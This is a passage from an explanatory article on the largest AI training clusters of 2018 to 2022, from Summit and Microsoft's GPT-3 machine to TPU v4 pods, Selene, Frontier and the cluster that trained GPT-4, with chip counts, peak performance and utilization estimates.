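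Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Berkeley Lab, Oak Ridge, NVIDIA Team Breaks Exaop Barrier* (2018) called the program the fastest deep learning algorithm reported to date. A genomics code had run faster on Summit, reaching 1,880 petaflop/s in mixed precision by the time of the launch, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Deploying Scientific AI Networks at Petaflop Scale on Secure Large Scale HPC* (2020) reports that the climate work shared the 2018 Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award.

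The run was at a far larger scale than anything AI companies had published, but it differed from the training of a frontier model in two ways. First, image-labeling networks of this kind typically have tens of millions of parameters, so data parallelism is enough. Engineers had to split each copy of GPT-3 over many GPUs, however, which makes high utilization much harder to reach. Second, the team was trying to show how fast the training could go, which doesn't require weeks of computing. One hour at 999 petaflop/s comes to 3.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, about 1% of what GPT-3 took.

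Training GPT-3 on all of Summit would have taken a little over five days at the speed per GPU that OpenAI later achieved. The hardware for a model of that size therefore existed in 2018, about two years before OpenAI published GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues are cautious about comparing such machines with later clusters because they found several systems from 2017 and 2018 well above the later growth trend, and most of these served scientific research rather than large training runs.

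### Microsoft's machine for OpenAI

At its Build conference on May 19, 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use (The Next Web, *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers*, 2020). It was the first to come from Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, which was partly for building supercomputers. Microsoft described a single system with 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 processor cores, and 400 gigabits per second of network capacity for each GPU server. The machine was part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and was much smaller than Summit or Facebook's cluster.

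If each GPU server held eight GPUs, as was usual, there were 1,250 of them. Dividing the 285,000 CPU cores among them would give 228 per server, several times what a GPU server of the time normally contained, so many of the cores were probably in separate servers without GPUs. Each GPU server had twice the network bandwidth of a Summit server, or about one and a half times as much per GPU.

Microsoft didn't name the type of GPU, but *Carbontracker* (2020) notes that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 specifies V100s on a cluster provided by Microsoft. Microsoft executives have since confirmed that this was the machine that trained GPT-3.

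At Build in 2024, Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said Microsoft had built its machine for OpenAI in 2019, while Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said 2020. Both may be right if construction started in one year and finished in the next. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper nine days after Microsoft announced the machine, so a large part of it must have been running well before May 2020.

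#### The "top five" claim

Microsoft said that the machine would rank among the top five on the TOP500 list. This was an estimate, because Microsoft never submitted a LINPACK result, but later accounts have tended to report it as an actual ranking. In 2024, for example, the journalist Simon Bisson wrote that the machine had "clocked in at number five" in the global rankings.

Whether the claim was reasonable can be checked using NVIDIA's 64-bit rating for the V100, which gives 10,000 of them a theoretical peak of 78 petaflop/s. Summit and Sierra, a similar V100 machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, both achieved about 75% of their theoretical peak on the test. At that rate, Microsoft's GPUs would have scored about 58 petaflop/s.

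When Microsoft made its announcement, the latest list was from November 2019. Fifth place on it belonged to Frontera, a machine in Texas that scored 23.5 petaflop/s, which Microsoft would have beaten easily. A month later, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku entered the June 2020 list at the top and pushed the others down. Fifth place went to the Chinese Tianhe-2A, with 61.4 petaflop/s according to TOP500. Microsoft's claim is borderline against that list, because its machine would have needed slightly better efficiency than Summit's or some contribution from its 285,000 processor cores.

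Microsoft also limited the claim to "publicly disclosed" supercomputers, which mattered because few people outside Facebook could have known how much computing power its V100s had. By the same calculation, they would have scored about 127 petaflop/s, second only to Summit in May 2020, if their network was good enough for LINPACK.

### Does GPT-3 fit on 10,000 V100s?

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, puts the training compute at 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The figure is easy to reproduce. A model of this kind performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads, and training triples this. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

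2 × 3 × 1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> ≈ 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

A cluster of 10,000 V100s running at its combined 16-bit peak of 1.25 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s would finish this in 2.9 days. At 21% utilization, it would take two weeks.

The actual speed was close to that. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2021) gives a measured value from OpenAI of 24.6 trillion operations per second for each V100 training GPT-3, or 20% of the chip's peak. At that speed, 10,000 GPUs need 14.8 days to train the model.

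Other estimates came out lower because they assumed faster GPUs:

| Estimate | Speed per GPU (trillion FLOP/s) | GPU-days | Days on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carbontracker* | 130 (full peak) | 28,000 | 2.8 |
| Narayanan and colleagues | about 35 (implied) | 105,000 | 10.5 |
| Patterson and colleagues | 24.6 (measured by OpenAI) | 148,000 | 14.8 |

*Carbontracker* assumed a slightly faster version of the V100 running at its theoretical maximum throughout, and so underestimated the GPU time by a factor of five.

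GPT-3's compute is consistent with about two weeks on 10,000 V100s, but this doesn't prove either the duration or the number of GPUs. Patterson and colleagues took the number of GPUs from an NVIDIA press release and calculated the duration from it. They noted that 2 weeks on 10,000 GPUs and 20 weeks on 1,000 were equivalent for their purpose, which was to estimate carbon emissions. The reliable figure is the total of about 148,000 GPU-days.

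OpenAI's paper suggests the run used fewer than 10,000 GPUs, since it says the training took place on "part of" Microsoft's cluster. On 5,000 GPUs, the run would have taken about a month. The cluster's confirmed installed size was 10,000 GPUs. That is also an upper limit on the number used in the run, if the paper and Microsoft's announcement describe the same machine at the same stage of construction.

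There was no obvious technical obstacle to using all 10,000 GPUs. The trillion-parameter model that Narayanan and colleagues trained had a saved state of 13.8 bytes per parameter. At that ratio, GPT-3's saved state would take up about 2.4 terabytes and fill 76 of the 32-gigabyte V100s. The 10,000 GPUs could then hold about 130 copies of the model, and a batch of 1,536 examples would give each copy about 12 to process.

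Even a run on half the machine would have been large for its time. Google's chatbot Meena, which Patterson and colleagues date to December 2019, trained for 30 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips, the number in a full pod. It used 1.12 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's total. However, Google's chips ran closer to their peak, averaging between 28% and 39% of it on four large language models from 2019 and 2020, compared with 20% for OpenAI's V100s.

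OpenAI also measured an average power draw of 330 watts per V100, including each GPU's share of the server and network equipment. Cooling and electrical losses added 10%. If GPT-3 was trained on all 10,000 GPUs, the training drew about 3.6 MW, half of what the standard formula gives for a V100 cluster of that size. The total energy was 1,287 megawatt-hours regardless of how many GPUs OpenAI used.

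## 2020 to 2022: TPU v4 pods, A100 clusters and national supercomputers

NVIDIA's A100 and Google's TPU v4 both went into service in 2020. The A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s and the TPU v4 has one of 275 trillion, each more than twice that of the chip it replaced. Over the next two years, companies built clusters of these chips, while China and the United States completed national supercomputers that could also train neural networks. The national machines had some of the highest peak speeds of the period, but companies trained the leading language models on their own clusters.

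| Machine | Date | Accelerators | 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene (NVIDIA) | 2020 | 4,480 A100 | 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Fire-Flyer 2 (DeepSeek) | 2021 | 10,000 A100 | 3.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Sunway OceanLight (China) | 2021 | about 100,000 many-core processors | at least 4.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Google's Oklahoma hub | 2022 | 32,768 TPU v4 | 9.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Frontier (Oak Ridge) | 2022 | 37,632 MI250X | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

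### The TPU v4 pod

A TPU v4 pod has 4,096 chips, four times as many as a TPU v3 pod, and its peak of 1.13 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s is nine times as high. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google connected the chips. As usual with its TPUs, Google published the details late, about three years after the first deployment.

Google could not simply enlarge the flat grid of its earlier pods. Some of the links joining the two ends of a row were already too long for electrical cables, and optical links cost more than ten times as much. A flat grid also has few links to carry traffic between its two halves. A 64-by-64 torus of 4,096 chips has 128 such links, while a 16-by-16-by-16 torus with the same number of chips has 512. For *N* chips, the number of these links grows with *N*<sup>1/2</sup> in two dimensions and with *N*<sup>2/3</sup> in three.

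The TPU v4 pod is a three-dimensional torus in which every chip has six links. It is built from racks of 64 chips, each rack forming a 4-by-4-by-4 cube with electrical wiring inside. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 outgoing optical links, for a total of 96. Links at matching positions on opposite faces run to the same switch, so each cube connects to 48 switches. Each switch has 128 working ports, two for each of the pod's 64 cubes.

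The switches contain tiny movable mirrors that reflect light from one fiber into another without reading or processing the data it carries. Google can tilt the mirrors in milliseconds to change which cubes are neighbors, without moving a cable. When a server in one cube fails, the switches can connect a working cube in its place.

Each server controls four chips, so a pod of 4,096 chips has 1,024 servers. Jouppi and colleagues consider server availability between 99.0% and 99.9%. If failures are independent, all 1,024 servers work at the same moment only 36% of the time at 99.9% availability, and almost never at 99%. A cube has only 16 servers, and at 99% availability all of them work 85% of the time. On average, about 54 of the 64 cubes are then usable, and any 48 of them can form a torus of 3,072 chips. Google ran benchmarks on all 4,096 chips, but its engineers found jobs of 3,072 much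 easier to schedule.

The switches also let Google start using each rack as soon as it was ready, whereas a TPU v3 pod was unusable until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips. Users could choose the shape of the torus to suit their model. In one test on 512 chips, an automated search for a better shape and division of the work made a language model train 2.3 times as fast as it did with a novice's setup. For GPT-3, the search improved on an expert's setup by a factor of 1.2.

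The optical network accounted for less than 5% of the pod's cost and less than 3% of its power. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that an InfiniBand network for the same 4,096 chips would need 568 switches instead of 48. In their simulations, adding up the chips' changes to the model took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long on such a network. But communication is only part of training, and they acknowledge that training overall might slow by as little as 10%. They consider losing the ability to work around faults a bigger drawback than the slowdown.

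Most jobs used only a small part of a pod. In a sample from one day in November 2022, about 73% used fewer than 512 chips and about 8% used 2,048 or more. Large language models made up 31% of TPU v4 training in October 2022, and recommendation systems, such as those that rank advertisements, made up much of the rest.

### Eight pods in Oklahoma

On May 11, 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2022), announced a "machine learning hub" in Mayes County, Oklahoma, for cloud customers, with eight TPU v4 pods and nearly nine exaflops (9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s) of computing power. *Google Cloud unveils world's largest publicly available ML hub* (Gupta and Sapozhnikov, 2022) states that this is peak performance and that each pod has 4,096 chips. At 275 trillion FLOP/s each, the hub's 32,768 chips have a combined peak of 9.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, about 2.6 times that of Summit.

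The chip count and peak are confirmed, but the date is less certain. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google was still installing the pods, and Google at first offered the service only as a preview. According to Google Cloud, Google later used the hub for four of its record results in MLPerf 2.0, an industry speed test, so at least part of the hub was working in 2022. These results don't show that all eight pods were complete.

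The eight pods count as one site because Google Cloud placed them in a single data center. The fast links between chips ended at the edge of each pod, so the pods did not form a single torus, and data traveling between them had to use the ordinary data-center network. Google reported no training run on all 32,768 chips.

Google gave no total for power either. Jouppi and colleagues measured an average of about 200 watts per chip, including memory, in benchmark runs, which comes to 6.6 MW for the whole hub. Multiplying that by the data center's PUE of 1.10 and the usual multiplier of 2.03, which may not suit Google's servers, gives about 15 MW.

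Google called the hub the world's largest "publicly available" one, which excludes clusters that companies, including Google, kept for themselves. By 2023, Google had deployed dozens of TPU v4 pods, of which only the eight in Oklahoma served cloud customers. Even two dozen pods would have had 98,304 chips and a combined peak of 2.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, nearly twice that of Frontier. The Oklahoma hub is the largest TPU v4 site on record, but Google did not disclose how many of its other pods shared a site and may well have had a larger one.

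The hub's ranking against A100 clusters depends on the number format. In 16-bit, its peak equals that of about 28,900 A100s. In 8-bit, the A100's peak doubles while the TPU v4's stays the same, so about 14,400 A100s would match the hub. Peak figures may also understate the TPU v4's speed in practice. Jouppi and colleagues found it 1.15 to 1.67 times as fast as the A100 on two MLPerf tests with about 4,100 chips each, even though the A100 has the higher 16-bit peak. The comparison used published results, but Google selected and interpreted them.

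### PaLM's run on 6,144 chips

PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, was the largest disclosed use of the TPU v4 in this period. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) report in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that Google trained it on 6,144 chips in two pods, the largest TPU configuration used for training up to then. The run used 3,072 chips in each pod, or 48 of the pod's 64 cubes.

Each pod held a complete copy of the model and processed half of every batch, so the two pods were data-parallel. Within a pod, Google combined data parallelism with tensor parallelism, which it calls model parallelism. This arrangement kept the most demanding traffic on the fast links of the torus. The pods exchanged only their changes to the model, once per batch, over the slower data-center network. These 540 billion changes come to about a terabyte at 16 bits each.

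The software that coordinated the pods, also called Pathways, has a central program that assigns work to "islands" of directly linked TPUs, each with its own scheduler. According to *Pathways* (2022), central control could slow training if the chips finished each piece of work before new instructions arrived. In tests with 2,048 TPUs, the delay disappeared once each piece took at least 35 milliseconds, a condition real models easily met. Language models of up to 11 billion parameters trained at exactly the same speed under Pathways as under Google's existing software. In 2023, Google extended training across pods to several data centers for its Gemini models.

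PaLM reached 57.8% of the chips' peak performance and, according to Jouppi and colleagues, sustained this for 50 days. This was partly due to the network. Google also changed the model's design so that two main parts of each layer, which normally run one after the other, could run at the same time, and it avoided pipeline parallelism and the idle time it causes.

PaLM's 57.8% utilization includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, so the share spent on useful work was lower. The 6,144 chips had a peak of 1.69 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, so they performed about 9.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. The climate program on Summit had reached almost the same speed in 2018, but only in a demonstration. Fifty days at PaLM's rate, without interruptions, would total 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This is an upper limit for the training compute in that period, because it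 includes the repeated calculations and any time lost to faults.

When Google announced the Oklahoma hub, it did not say whether the two pods used to train PaLM were among the hub's eight. If they were, the training run used 19% of the hub's chips.

### Selene and the trillion-parameter test

NVIDIA built Selene, its own A100 cluster, in three weeks in the spring of 2020. Houston's *DGX A100 SuperPOD* lists 2,240 GPUs in 280 servers, connected by 494 InfiniBand switches. By the end of the year, NVIDIA had doubled the machine to 560 servers, or 4,480 GPUs, according to Caulfield's *Role of the New Machine*. More than 450 NVIDIA employees shared it for work that included language models, self-driving cars and genomics.

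Caulfield gives Selene's "peak AI performance" as nearly 2.8 exaflops, but according to a footnote, this figure assumes sparsity. The peak for ordinary training is half as high, 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. NVIDIA's *Take the A100 Train* gives 3.9 exaflops for Perlmutter, a US government scientific research machine with about 6,200 A100s. This figure must also include sparsity, because 6,200 A100s have an ordinary 16-bit peak of only 1.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

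Even when halved, Selene's peak was slightly higher than that of the 10,000 V100s Microsoft had installed for OpenAI. Selene reached 63.4 petaflop/s on LINPACK, which put it fifth on the November 2020 TOP500 list. One of the standard units NVIDIA used to build Selene reached 26.2 billion operations per second per watt on LINPACK. At that efficiency, Selene would have drawn about 2.4 MW during the test, less than a quarter of Summit's power draw.

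In Selene's best-known language-model experiment, a 2021 scaling test, Narayanan and colleagues ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 of its GPUs, 69% of the total. Each GPU performed 163 trillion operations per second, 52% of peak, for a combined 502 petaflop/s. They also tested smaller models on fewer GPUs, starting with 1.7 billion parameters on 32. From the smallest test to the largest, the number of GPUs grew 96-fold and the total speed 114-fold. Speed grew faster because larger models have larger matrices, which GPUs multiply more efficiently. This gain outweighed the extra communication that normally makes GPUs less efficient as their number grows.

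The researchers used two methods to keep the GPUs busy. The first reduced idle time in the pipeline. Instead of one block of layers, such as layers 1 to 4, each GPU held separate groups, such as layers 1 and 2 and layers 9 and 10, so that it could start its next piece of work sooner. With *v* groups of layers on each GPU, *p* pipeline stages and *m* portions per batch, the idle time as a share of useful time falls to

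(1/*v*) × (*p* − 1)/*m*

The drawback is that the GPUs must pass results between stages *v* times as often.

The second method made this extra traffic manageable by removing duplicate data sent between servers. With tensor parallelism, all eight GPUs in a server end up with the same results, and each would otherwise send a full copy to the next server. Instead, each GPU sent one eighth of the results through its own network card, and the GPUs in the receiving server then exchanged their pieces over the much faster links inside it.

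The test measured speed, and the researchers did not train the model fully. They estimated that full training would take 84 days, using this formula:

training time ≈ 8*TP*/(*nX*)

In this formula, a model with *P* parameters trains on *T* tokens, and each of the *n* GPUs performs *X* operations per second. With 450 billion tokens, a trillion parameters and 3,072 GPUs each performing 1.63 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, the result is about 7.2 million seconds, or 84 days. The factor is 8 instead of the usual 6 because it includes the repeated calculations.

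Selene did train a somewhat smaller model. This was Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, which NVIDIA developed with Microsoft. Narang and Chowdhery give its run size as 2,240 A100s, exactly half of Selene. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) shows how much speed the developers could have gained from more of the machine if they kept the batch size the same:

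| A100s | Seconds per batch | Trillion operations per second per GPU | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,240 | 60.1 | 126 | 40% |
| 2,800 | 50.2 | 121 | 39% |
| 3,360 | 44.4 | 113 | 36% |

The model trained 35% faster with 50% more GPUs. In the 2021 test, a model of the same size had reached 163 trillion operations per second per GPU with a larger batch. The 52% from that test is therefore a poor guide to what NVIDIA achieved with the finished model.

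### Fire-Flyer 2

In 2021, Chinese engineers built Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster with 10,000 A100s, more than twice as many as Selene, in about 1,250 servers. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) is an account by its builders, who work at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Although it appeared three years after construction, the paper makes Fire-Flyer 2 one of the best-documented private clusters of its size.

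The engineers designed Fire-Flyer 2 mainly for models with fewer than a billion parameters, which fit on one GPU. They used a cheaper version of the A100 on a standard plug-in (PCIe) card, without NVIDIA's fast links between all eight GPUs in a server. Each server had a single 200-gigabit network card, while NVIDIA's standard A100 server has nine, including one for storage. As a result, Fire-Flyer 2 had about 3 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per GPU to other servers, compared with 25 on Selene.

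The network had two zones with about 600 GPU servers each. Within a zone, 40 switches connected to the servers and 20 more connected those switches to one another, enough for 800 connections. Nearly 200 storage servers had links to both zones, so all the GPUs could read the same data. Because only a few links joined the zones directly, the scheduling software allowed at most one job at a time to span both. Such a job added up its changes to the model along a tree of servers in which only one pair had to communicate between zones.

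This design needed only 122 switches. An and colleagues calculate that a cluster of NVIDIA's standard servers with 10,000 network connections would need 1,320. They compare the costs in relative units:

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | NVIDIA's standard design |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 350 | 4,000 |
| Servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Total | 11,600 | 23,000 |

The network cost less than a tenth as much, but that accounts for only about a third of the total saving, and the rest came from cheaper servers. Each GPU ran matrix multiplication at about 83% of the speed of the standard A100. Each server drew 2.5 kW instead of 4.2 kW, which implies about 3.1 MW for all the GPU servers, excluding storage, switches and cooling.

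The cheaper design also required more work on software. The engineers wrote a program that adds up changes to the model on each server's CPUs while the GPUs keep computing, and it outperformed NVIDIA's communication software on these servers. When large language models became important, the engineers added bridges that linked the GPUs in pairs at 600 gigabytes per second. Tensor parallelism could then use fast links between two GPUs, compared with eight on Selene.

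Fire-Flyer 2 was used for early language-model training as well as for smaller models. It had 10,000 GPUs installed, though An and colleagues describe typical jobs as needing hundreds. The full cluster could run a single job, but its network best suited many medium-sized ones.

### Sunway OceanLight

Sunway OceanLight, the successor to Sunway TaihuLight, is the hardest machine of this period to classify. China never submitted it to the TOP500 list, which TaihuLight led from 2016 to 2018, so most of what outsiders know comes from researchers who used it. In 2021, one team simulated a quantum circuit on it at about 4.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second in mixed precision. Its 16-bit peak must be at least that high, which is above Summit's 3.5 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

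Whether this made OceanLight the largest AI cluster of 2021 depends on what counts as an AI chip. It has no GPUs. Its processors have 390 cores each and perform both the general computing and the heavy arithmetic. For chips that are not in an existing list of AI hardware, Pilz and colleagues look for these features:

- support for number formats common in AI training, such as 16-bit;
- dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices;
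- memory with high bandwidth;
- use in training at least one model from Epoch AI's list of notable models.

OceanLight's processors support 16-bit arithmetic, but they appear to lack separate matrix circuits like the V100's tensor cores, and their ordinary memory is several times slower than an A100's. Under a strict definition, they are not AI chips. An and colleagues call OceanLight's predecessor, TaihuLight, unsuitable for AI training because it has no 16-bit arithmetic, but that objection does not apply to OceanLight.

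In 2022, a Chinese team presented BaGuaLu, a system for training very large language models on OceanLight. It used more than 37 million of the machine's cores, or about 96,000 processors, and ran a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at just over 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. The model was a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, so its parameter count is not comparable with GPT-3's or PaLM's. The team was demonstrating speed and capacity and did not produce a leading language model, but the work showed that OceanLight could do the type of computation AI training requires at about the same speed as PaLM's 6,144 TPUs.

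### Frontier

In late May 2022, less than three weeks after Google announced its Oklahoma hub, Oak Ridge's Frontier took first place on the TOP500 list. It has 9,408 servers with four AMD MI250X chips each, or 37,632 in total. Its power capacity is about 40 MW, though it drew about 21 MW during the LINPACK test. Its 16-bit peak of 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s was 60% higher than the Google hub's.

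Chip counts for Frontier can differ by a factor of two because each MI250X contains two separate dies (pieces of silicon), and software treats each die as a GPU. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024) counts dies, listing 75,264 "effective GPUs". Each die has a 16-bit peak of 191.5 trillion FLOP/s, half that of an MI250X, so both ways of counting give the same total peak.

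In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 "GPUs", the same number as in NVIDIA's test on Selene. They counted each die as a GPU, and each MI250X chip has two dies, so the test used 1,536 chips, about 4% of Frontier. It reached 32% of the chips' peak, or about 188 petaflop/s, compared with 502 on Selene. A model of GPT-3's size reached 36% of peak on 512 chips.

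The researchers were looking for efficient ways to train, and did not train either model to completion. Much of their work was adapting software written for NVIDIA's chips. They converted the code with an automatic tool and built some components in advance, because the software could not build them during a run as it did on NVIDIA machines. When they added more copies of the trillion-parameter model and enlarged the batch to match, the speed per chip did not fall. When they added copies without enlarging the batch, they achieved 87% of the ideal speedup.

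Frontier's network was less suited to this work than Selene's. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* describes its bandwidth as relatively limited compared with machines built for AI. Each server had 100 gigabytes per second to other servers, half as much as on Selene. But a Frontier server had less computing power, so its bandwidth relative to peak performance was only about a fifth lower. The gap was larger inside the server, with 100 gigabytes per second between chips compared with 600 between Selene's GPUs. Tensor parallelism depends on these internal links, so their lower speed may be one reason for the lower utilization.

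Frontier had enough capacity for much larger runs. *Democratizing AI* (Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested language-model training on 16,384 chips (32,768 dies), or 44% of the machine, and reached about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, 22% of those chips' peak. At that utilization, all of Frontier's chips could have repeated GPT-3's training in about 28 hours. It would have taken about 17 hours at the 36% utilization that Dash and colleagues measured on 512 chips. Dash and colleagues also considered training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. This would take 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or about ten months on the whole machine even at 32% of peak. The models researchers trained on Frontier, such as the MatGPT series for materials science, served scientific purposes.

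### The largest machines and the largest runs

The table compares the main language-model runs and tests whose accelerator counts are known. It omits OceanLight because of the doubts about its processors. It includes DeepMind's Gopher model for comparison, using the run size given by Narang and Chowdhery.

| Run or test | Accelerators | Peak of those chips (FLOP/s) | Share of peak reached | Trained fully? |
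|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 2021 | up to 4,096 TPU v3 | 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> | – | Yes |
| Trillion-parameter test on Selene, 2021 | 3,072 A100 | 9.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 52% | No |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 2021 | 2,240 A100 | 7.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 40% | Yes |
| PaLM, 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 57.8% | Yes |
| Trillion-parameter test on Frontier, 2023 | 1,536 MI250X | 5.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 32% | No |
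| Larger test on Frontier, 2024 | 16,384 MI250X | 6.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 22% | No |

The chips that trained PaLM together had only 12% of Frontier's peak performance. But Google could reserve them for 50 days, while national laboratories had to divide their machines among many scientific projects. Google had also designed the chips, the network and the software to work together. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, companies owned 40% of the AI computing power in 2019 and 80% in 2025.

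Companies' own clusters were also growing quickly. Meta started its Research SuperCluster in early 2022 with 6,080 A100s, which already had a slightly higher combined peak performance than the chips that trained PaLM. That year OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a much larger Microsoft cluster. Outside estimates put that cluster's peak a little below that of Google's Oklahoma hub in 16-bit arithmetic and well above it in 8-bit.

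## 2022: the cluster that trained GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing details of the cluster that trained it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not give the model's size, hardware or training compute. OpenAI attributed the omission to competition and safety, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason. Outsiders' knowledge of the cluster comes from Microsoft executives, who gave few numbers, and from analysts, who seldom named the sources of their precise figures.

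Even the charts in the report hide the total. To show that it could predict GPT-4's performance in advance, OpenAI fitted a curve to the results of much smaller models:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>b</sup> + *c*

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *C* is its training compute, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. The smaller models had at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 on the chart, so readers can see the ratios between models but not the absolute amounts of compute.

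The credits give a better idea of the scale of the work. They list ten people under "compute cluster scaling", eight under "hardware correctness" and 24 under "training run babysitting", with some people in more than one group.

### What Microsoft confirmed

Microsoft's Kevin Scott gave the clearest statement about the date at the company's Build conference in May 2024, when he described the system that trained GPT-4 as "delivered in 2022". He compared the machines Microsoft had built for OpenAI to sea animals. The V100 machine that trained GPT-3 was a shark, the GPT-4 system was an orca, and the one Microsoft had just deployed was a whale. He gave no chip counts. Outside estimates imply that the GPT-4 system had about six times the peak performance of the GPT-3 machine, but the animal comparison is too imprecise to confirm that.

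*How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI*, published by Microsoft in September 2023, is the source for the location. It describes a supercomputer in Iowa, built for OpenAI, as among the largest in the world, and adds that "those systems" were instrumental in developing GPT-4. The plural leaves some doubt about which machine was where. Katie Mayer, who managed OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, called Iowa the place where the companies' supercomputing work began, so the V100 machine may have been there too. Microsoft had several data-center campuses in West Des Moines and did not say which one housed the GPT-4 machine.

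In March 2023, Nidhi Chappell, who was in charge of Azure's AI computing products, described "literally tens of thousands of co-located GPUs" on one InfiniBand network. In the same article, Microsoft says training jobs span "thousands" of GPUs. Microsoft has therefore confirmed that it installed tens of thousands of GPUs, but the number used to train GPT-4 remains unconfirmed.

Dina Bass of Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had linked tens of thousands of A100s for OpenAI's cluster. Microsoft's own article did not name the chip. Bass interviewed Chappell and other executives for her story, which TechCentral republished. Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud business, told her that the project had "probably" cost more than several hundred million dollars. Epoch AI's estimate of about $560 million for the hardware is consistent with that.

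### The estimate of 25,000 A100s

The most widely used figures come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. Patel and Wong (2023) wrote in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* on July 10 that they had gathered information on the model "from many sources". SemiAnalysis reserved the figures for paying subscribers, but other sites reposted them. According to one repost, Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilization, or about 2.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total. That is 68 times the training compute of GPT-3.

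The arithmetic is easy to check. At 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s each, 25,000 A100s have a 16-bit peak of 7.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Multiplying this by the length of the run and the utilization gives:

| Length of run | At 32% utilization | At 36% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.94 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2.18 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 100 days | 2.16 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2.43 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

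The published total of 2.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP fits a 100-day run at the lower utilization and a 90-day run at the higher one. Someone appears to have calculated the utilization range by dividing that total by the cluster's peak output over each period, which gives 32% and 35%. If so, the range follows from the other figures and adds no evidence for them.

The token count provides another check. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* lists about 13 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, a total of 2.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP implies about 276 billion parameters used per token. This is plausible, since Patel and Wong describe a model with more than a trillion parameters that uses only some of them at a time. The leaked cost of $63 million fits less closely. At the assumed price of $1 per GPU-hour, it would pay for 105 days on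 25,000 A100s, slightly longer than the stated range.

These checks show that the leaked figures are consistent with one another, but they don't confirm the chip count, because a smaller cluster could have done the same work in more time. At the same utilization, 20,000 A100s would have needed 113 to 125 days.

### NVIDIA's remark

The best candidate for independent support is a remark by Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, in his March 2024 keynote. According to a transcript by Rex 五四三, *黃仁勳講稿|2024 GTC*, he said that training a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters took "3 to 5 months or so" with 25,000 "amperes", meaning GPUs of the Ampere generation, which includes the A100.

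Huang then said that training the same model on 8,000 newer GPUs, of the H100's generation, would take 90 days. *The NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Live Blog* (Smith and Bonshor, 2024) also records this figure. At 35% of their 16-bit peak, 8,000 H100s would perform 2.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days, which matches the SemiAnalysis total.

NVIDIA made the chips and was well placed to know how many Microsoft had bought. But Huang didn't name GPT-4, and he qualified the duration with "apparently". The number 25,000 had also been circulating for eight months, so he may have been repeating it. His remark is still some evidence for the figure, since he is unlikely to have used one he knew to be far off.

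Other sources that give this number add less evidence. Epoch AI's entry for the cluster quotes the SemiAnalysis figures and grades them "Likely", a step below "Confirmed". *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025), a later SemiAnalysis article, also puts the Iowa cluster at about 25,000 A100s, but Patel was an author of both estimates.

### Keeping the GPUs in step

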